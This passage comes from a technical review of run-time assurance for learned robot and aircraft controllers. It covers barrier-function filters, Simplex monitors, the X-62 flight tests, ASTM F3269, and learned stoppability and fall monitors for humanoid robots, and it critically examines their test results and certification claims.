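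A designer can meet that condition for the robot by including the braking limit in h. If h is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, full braking satisfies the inequality whenever h is zero or more. The states where h is zero or more are the recoverable set, so a designer who uses a barrier function still has to know how hard the robot can brake.

Sources disagree about whether such filters make the controls smoother. Hobbs and colleagues write that the filters eliminate the chatter of a system that switches back and forth, while *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chatter as one of the filters' drawbacks. The disagreement probably comes from measurement noise. In an exact model the correction grows smoothly, but on a real machine, noise can turn the constraint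 on and off repeatedly near the boundary of the safe region.

Some researchers use the filter only in training. The controllers in *CBF-RL* (2025) learn with a barrier filter and then run without one. Training this way may well make the controller safer, but it leaves no separate safeguard to certify.

### A pilot trying to break the limits

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a barrier-function filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The filter repeatedly simulated a fallback manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to calculate the remaining margin. It then blended the pilot's command with the fallback's:

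command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 at the boundary. Blending takes less computation than searching for the closest safe command, which helps when the model is as complicated as an aircraft's.

The researchers ran 14 tests in five flights, with limits on altitude, position and the load on the pilot. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the filter kept the aircraft between them. In another the pilot pulled hard on the stick to try to exceed a limit of 4 g. The filter's command stayed within the limit, but the aircraft responded with a slight delay and overshot by a fraction of a g. The researchers count all 14 tests as successes, which is reasonable for a comfort limit that the aircraft can safely exceed by a small amount, but a limit at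 which the wing breaks would need a margin for the overshoot.

A pilot deliberately trying to exceed the limits is a demanding test, but a neural network can reverse its commands many times a second, faster than a pilot can. Blending may also work less smoothly elsewhere. In a simulation in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025), a blended filter kept a plane inside a geofence but made it oscillate along the boundary. The US Air Force has since put a third-party autonomous agent on the X-62 to evaluate updated safety constraints, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

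### A real robot that did not match its model

Jäger and colleagues built a Simplex system for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its planned path. The fallback was a simple path-following program in two versions. The slower one could recover from more positions, and the faster one usually returned to the path sooner. They calculated the sets of states each version could recover from beforehand, which took a laptop about 100 minutes per version. While the robot was driving, the monitor only had to look up whether the predicted state was in the right set for the curve ahead. The lookup took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period.

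In most tests, the researchers imitated a dangerous controller by reversing the steering. The table gives the robot's largest distance from its path for different look-ahead times. The look-ahead time is how far ahead the monitor predicted the effect of the current command.

| Look-ahead | Idealised simulation | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.3 m | 11.4 m |
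| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | Not tested | 0.9 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |

In 4,000 idealised runs, the monitor only had to check one control period ahead, because the simulated robot followed the same equations as the proof, which let it change its speed and turning rate instantly. The real robot took time to respond, so by the time the monitor detected a problem one period ahead, the fallback could no longer keep the robot within a metre of the path.

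With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, 3 of 129 interventions on the real robot still broke the limit. All three happened when the system could use both versions of the fallback, and the researchers attribute them to switching directly to the faster version. With 0.75 seconds, none of 70 interventions broke the limit. That is a good result for a prototype, but if the true failure rate were 4 per cent per intervention, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 70 interventions. The researchers also found the 0.75 seconds by trial, so the original proof does not cover it. They suggest adding wheel slip and response delays to the calculation.

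A neural network trained to imitate a person then drove three runs on an urban test track. It needed about one intervention per run and stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. The look-ahead was 0.6 seconds, between a value that had failed and one that had worked. Three runs with so few interventions are weak evidence of how the fallback would cope with a network that was seriously wrong.

On a legged robot, the recoverable set has to account for what happens after the immediate danger. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares three filters on a four-legged Unitree Go2 jumping across a gap, with 1,000 simulated attempts each. A filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. A second often got the robot across but did not require it to stay safe afterwards, so the robot could still fall on landing. The most successful filter allowed only commands after which the robot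 could still land safely and then hold a stable stance, and it also worked on the real robot.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned this architecture into requirements for unmanned aircraft in F3269. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Besides the monitor, switch and fallback, it requires an "input manager", which checks data before the trusted parts use them. For instance, the input manager should reject a compass reading outside 0 to 360 degrees and compare independent measurements for consistency.

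Designers must define the limits that keep the aircraft safe and set a trigger threshold far enough inside them for the fallback to work. They must also quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts during switching, and detect failures in the monitor and fallback.

The aircraft may use the learned controller only where both a monitor and a fallback work. If a drone's only fallback is the parachute described earlier, which needs 25 metres to open, then below that height the monitor could detect a dangerous command but the drone would have no working fallback. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that designers must cover such a gap with another fallback or keep the learned controller from operating there.

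F3269 does not set a failure rate. The required level of assurance comes from a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard, say that the trusted parts need the same level as the function they supervise. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the monitor and fallback have to meet the strictest level. The manufacturer should then be able to update the learned part after certification with few changes to the approval.

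### How much still needs certification

The main attraction of run-time assurance is the claim that only the trusted parts need certification. Hobbs and colleagues argue that verifying safety does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers can change that controller without repeating the verification. If they are right, a company that retrains its robots every month would not have to collect millions of test hours for each version.

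A drive's safely-limited speed function, for example, limits measured joint speed using the drive's own measurements and no data from the learned program. Engineers can therefore calculate its PFH in the usual way, and retraining the program does not change that value.

The wheeled robot's monitor also needs the distance to the nearest obstacle. If a neural network supplies that distance, the network becomes part of the safety function, like a camera that replaces a light curtain, and needs all the evidence that run-time assurance was supposed to make unnecessary. An input manager might not detect that the network had missed a person, because "nothing within 10 metres" is a valid reading. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception. Because learned components often share faults, it favours pairing a learned component with a different algorithm or type of sensor.

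Shared hardware causes similar problems, even if the monitor uses no learning. Suppose the controller and monitor share a speed sensor, and a wrong wheel diameter in its settings makes it read 1.6 m/s when the robot is moving at 2 m/s. The monitor then waits until the obstacle is 1.3 metres away before braking, and the robot hits it at about 1.4 m/s. A failure in a shared power supply can disable both the monitor and the controller. A wheeled robot with spring-applied brakes would still stop, but a drone would lose its fallback along with its controller. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore calls for a safety case that examines shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory.

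Frequent switching also weakens the claim. Two controllers that are each stable alone can make a machine unstable if it keeps alternating between them, so designers usually return control to the learned controller only when the machine is well inside the recoverable set. Even a clean switch can fail. If a fallback fails once in 10,000 uses and the learned controller triggers it 100 times an hour, the machine has a dangerous failure every 100 hours on average. If the controller triggers it only once in 100 hours, the average rises to a million hours. The risk therefore depends on the quality of the learned controller, and certifiers need evidence of how often it will trigger the fallback. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor controller.

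Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, found a way to use a learned fallback, even though that seems to defeat the purpose of having a fallback. Their system checks each manoeuvre that the fallback proposes before relying on it. If a proposal fails the check, the machine can follow the last one that passed. They prove that the architecture is safe and use it with neural networks to prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, although the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the checking program and its model of the machine instead of on the fallback, and Jäger and colleagues' robot showed how far a real machine can depart from such a model.

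This method is poorly suited to humanoids. A stored sequence of joint movements will not keep a humanoid upright after an unexpected push, so its fallback has to keep reacting, and simulating that fallback requires predicting how each foot will grip the floor. If the simulation is too slow or inaccurate, the monitor needs another way to estimate whether the robot can still stop without falling, such as a network trained on the outcomes of many earlier stops.

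## Learned monitors that predict whether a stop will succeed

PRISM is a method of training a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can stop safely from its present state if someone presses the stop button. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens described it in March 2026 in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*.

### The safe-stoppable envelope

The answer depends on the fallback controller as well as on the robot's state. A fallback that raises the arms may hit a shelf that another fallback would miss. The researchers therefore use one fixed fallback, which brings the robot to an upright stance with both feet on the floor and its arms in a set position beside the body. For any state x, the network estimates:

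V(x) = the probability that the fallback, starting from x, reaches this stance within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint passing its limit

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses. The stoppable states form the "safe-stoppable envelope". With α at 0.99, it contains only states from which at least 99 stops in 100 should succeed.

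The monitor can show an operator whether a stop would work now, or it can start the fallback itself when V(x) drops below α. In the second case, α has to be high, because at α = 0.5 the robot would begin to stop only once the stop was as likely to fail as to succeed.

### Training on simulated stops

In the experiments, a Unitree G1 picked up an object from a conveyor cart, walked to another area and released it. Training followed these steps:

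1. The robot performs the task while a computer records its joint positions and, from three cameras, its place in the room.
2. A simulator puts a virtual robot into one of the recorded states and starts the fallback.
3. The computer labels the state safe if the virtual robot reaches the stance, and unsafe if it falls or hits something.
4. The network learns to predict the label from the state.
5. The researchers check where the network makes its largest errors. They then record three more runs and take closely spaced samples from similar moments, with sparse samples elsewhere.
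6. They retrain the network on all the samples and repeat the process.

A simulator can restart from any recorded moment, whereas a real robot would have to return to the same state before each trial and might break if the stop failed.

Most of the failures were probably collisions rather than falls. The fallback does not account for the robot's surroundings, and in a typical failed stop the legs stayed still while the upper body hit something. The danger scores peaked while the robot was picking up or putting down the object and stayed low during steady walking, so the results are weak evidence about stops in mid-stride, where balance is hardest.

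When the researchers sampled simulated runs evenly, 28.7 per cent of the states were unsafe, although they describe such states as rare. A stop at a random moment would therefore have failed more than a quarter of the time. A robot that had to stay inside the envelope could hardly ever finish this task, so the fallback needs improving however accurate the monitor is.

### How many unsafe states it detected

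The table compares PRISM with networks trained on evenly spaced samples.

| Test | Training method | Runs | Samples | Unsafe states detected | Safe states passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation | Even sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation | Even sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real robot | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
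| Real robot | Even sampling | 20 | 4,169 | 88.7% | 82.2% |
| Real robot | Even sampling | 33 | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

In simulation, PRISM detected nearly 10 percentage points more of the unsafe states than a network trained on about the same number of evenly drawn samples. Some of that gain may come from more varied data, because PRISM drew its samples from 54 runs and the other network from 30. When both used 54 runs, the other network did slightly better but needed 71 per cent more samples. PRISM's detection rate rose unevenly, from 73.5 per cent after nine rounds of refinement to 77.2 after 13 and 87.9 after 17, so the final figure might shift by several points if someone repeated the training.

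The real-robot test used five new runs, in which the robot worked among virtual obstacles that the researchers could see through an augmented-reality headset. The robot's states were real, but the stops appear to have been simulated, as in training. The 94.1 per cent is therefore evidence that the network can handle real sensor readings and postures, but not that a real G1 would have stopped as predicted. On the same 33 training runs, PRISM detected 0.8 points more unsafe states than even sampling and passed 7.3 points fewer safe ones. A slightly more cautious threshold might have produced the same trade-off.

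The researchers then varied the simulated physics. Detection stayed near 88 per cent when they changed the joint damping or motor settings, and was 86.5 per cent with lower friction. With higher friction it dropped to 74.7 per cent. The researchers attribute this drop to the robot's feet gripping the floor in a hard stop, when they would normally slip a little, so that the robot tips over their edges. Higher friction also raised the share of unsafe states from 30.5 to 36.8 per cent, so the monitor was less reliable when stopping was more dangerous. A new rubber mat on a factory floor might have a similar effect.

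### Choosing the threshold

A more cautious threshold detects more unsafe states but rejects more safe ones. These results come from simulation, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe states:

| Threshold | Unsafe states detected | Safe states passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| 0.55 | 89.1% | 96.8% |
| 0.53 | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| 0.51 | 96.5% | 88.3% |
| 0.49 | 98.4% | 78.6% |
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 62.1% |

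Here a lower threshold is more cautious, the reverse of how α is defined, so the threshold probably applies to the predicted chance of failure. More than a third of the safe states have scores between 0.47 and 0.57. This is odd because simulated stops from a given state nearly always ended the same way, so a well-calibrated network would give most states a probability close to 0 or 1. The score seems good enough to rank states by danger, but it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a stop will succeed.

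One run of the task takes about 7,500 time steps, and roughly 5,300 of them are safe. A monitor that passes 94.3 per cent of safe states would raise a false alarm at about 300 of the safe steps. The alarms would come in clusters, but any one of them would stop the robot.

False alarms are dangerous if a humanoid may fall each time it stops. Suppose one stop in 1,000 ends in a fall, even from states that the monitor rates as safe. A robot that needs to stop once a day would fall about once every three years. If false alarms also stop it 20 times an hour, it would fall about every 50 hours, and nearly all the falls would be due to false alarms. A designer could use a gentler response to most alarms, such as making the robot wait before it reaches for an object.

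### Does 99 per cent accuracy meet SIL 2?

The researchers write that detecting hazards with over 99 per cent reliability "fundamentally satisfies the stringent risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2". They probably mean the low-demand limit of one failure in 100 demands, but *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) notes that low-demand limits are for parts that are rarely used.

The G1 enters a dangerous phase whenever it picks up or puts down an object. Suppose it does this 40 times an hour and the monitor misses 0.6 per cent of these phases. The monitor then misses one about every four hours, while the high-demand limit for SIL 2 is one dangerous failure in a million hours. Arguably, a miss hurts nobody unless the robot also has to stop at that moment. If it has to stop during a dangerous phase once in 250 hours, the stop fails about once in 40,000 hours, which is still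 25 times the limit.

Even the 0.6 per cent understates the problem, because the researchers counted individual states rather than phases. Suppose a test contains 100 dangerous phases with 150 sampled states each, and the monitor misses 93 of the 15,000 states. The same error rate could mean that the monitor misses 93 states in one phase and none in the other 99, or that it misses the first state in 93 different phases, so that nearly every alarm comes slightly late.

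*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a more careful way to estimate a system's failure probability from a network's errors. For an emergency braking system, it enters the probability that a network misses a sign in an image into a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine. The calculation treats misses as random, but the paper notes that in the worst case the network gives the same wrong answer every time. A humanoid's monitor could also repeat the same wrong answer if its training runs never included a certain arm posture.

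The safety function also includes the cameras, the computer and the fallback controller. If the fallback fails in one stop in 50 from states the monitor passes, even a perfect alarm signal cannot bring the whole function below one failure in 100. Three of the Siemens researchers behind PRISM also wrote *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, which appeared five months later. That paper rightly describes the monitor's output as "a probabilistic confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee" and adds that it does not by itself provide a case for a PFH or for diagnostic coverage.

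The claim also relies on the most favourable result. By the same reasoning, the 94.1 per cent from the real robot's runs would qualify only for SIL 1, and the 74.7 per cent with higher friction would not qualify for any SIL. Showing a failure probability below one in 100 takes about 300 failure-free trials, and five runs with one pick-up and one release each provide only ten.

A SIL would also require evidence about systematic failures. For this monitor, certifiers would want an argument that the recorded runs cover the robot's work, proof that the simulator reproduces contact and friction well enough, and a rule for when to retrain. Moving the conveyor by 10 centimetres or changing the fallback in any way would change which states are safe.

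The study does support using such a monitor during design. It shows engineers where and when a particular fallback fails, with over 40 per cent fewer simulated stops than sampling evenly would need for similar accuracy. The researchers suggest using these failures to improve the fallback, or adding a recovery controller that first brings the robot back into the envelope. In this task, a simple rule that keeps the arms low near the conveyor might remove many of the unsafe states, and a certifier could check the rule by reading it.

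### How much accuracy survives on a real robot

The same Carnegie Mellon laboratory has tested a related kind of network against real outcomes. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks entirely in simulation to predict whether a G1 would lose its balance if it kept using its ordinary walking controller. They then pushed a real G1 and compared the predictions with what happened. The table gives the share of states leading to a loss of balance that each network wrongly classified as safe.

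| What the network learned from | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| The full outcome of each run | 0.09% | 19.9% |
| Many steps ahead (the new method) | 0.21% | 20.3% |
| Two steps ahead on average | 31.9% | 18.8% |
| One step ahead (an older method) | 49.3% | 45.2% |

The new method missed nearly 100 times as many of these states on the real robot as in simulation. The network that learned from full outcomes did no better, so the learning method is probably not the main cause. Chen and colleagues suspect noise in the robot's sensors. The two-step version was about 150 times worse than the new method in simulation but slightly better on the real robot, so a developer choosing by simulation alone would have picked the wrong one for this test. In a separate collision test, the researchers threw balls at the robot, and the new method's miss rate rose from 6.1 per cent in simulation to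 30.5 per cent on the real robot.

### Predicting falls

Fall predictors face the same trade-off, which for them also involves warning time. The predictor that Meng and colleagues built for the G1 wrongly flags 0.06 per cent of stable states and gives 0.41 seconds' warning. Other settings gave 0.29 seconds with 0.04 per cent false alarms, or 0.70 seconds with 0.16 per cent. Because the predictor runs 50 times a second, a rate of 0.06 per cent means about 108 false alarms an hour. Ordinary work should produce fewer, because the test data contained many pushes, slips and sensor faults. In push tests on a real G1, the predictor raised no false alarms.

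*Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) tested a fall predictor on the humanoid Digit while it was standing. In simulation, the predictor raised no false alarms, and switching to the manufacturer's own controller after an alarm prevented 97 per cent of falls. The training data contained only pushes to the middle of the back. When the pushes came from other directions, the false alarm rate rose to 8 per cent on average and 13 per cent for pushes to the side. Extra training on side pushes brought the rate back almost to zero. The researchers could not count false alarms on the real robot because the recovery controller took over after every alarm, so they could not tell whether Digit would have fallen without it. A factory could avoid this problem by first running a monitor that records its alarms without acting on them.

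Some newer systems use such predictions to choose between a stop and a fall. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes two separate estimators, and the robot attempts a stop only if both rate it as feasible. Otherwise, its motors only resist movement while it falls. A false alarm is therefore more serious than in PRISM, because it makes the robot fall when it could have stopped.

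Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, let a humanoid choose during a flip whether to finish it, abandon it and land on both feet, or fall in a way that protects the head and hands. In simulation, their predictor detected 91.7 per cent of falls an average of 0.42 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. On a real LimX Oli humanoid, it classified all 13 flips correctly, including five failures. Five failures are too few to establish a low miss rate, because a predictor that missed 45 per cent of failures would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all five.

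Under strong disturbances, the simulated robot fell in 37.9 per cent of flips and hit its head in 27.7 per cent. The full system reduced these figures to 26.1 and 1.6 per cent. A version that always tried to land on its feet fell in only 7.4 per cent of flips but hit its head in 5.0 per cent. Ju and colleagues favour the full system because they want to protect the hardware. The version that falls less often would probably be safer for someone standing next to the robot.
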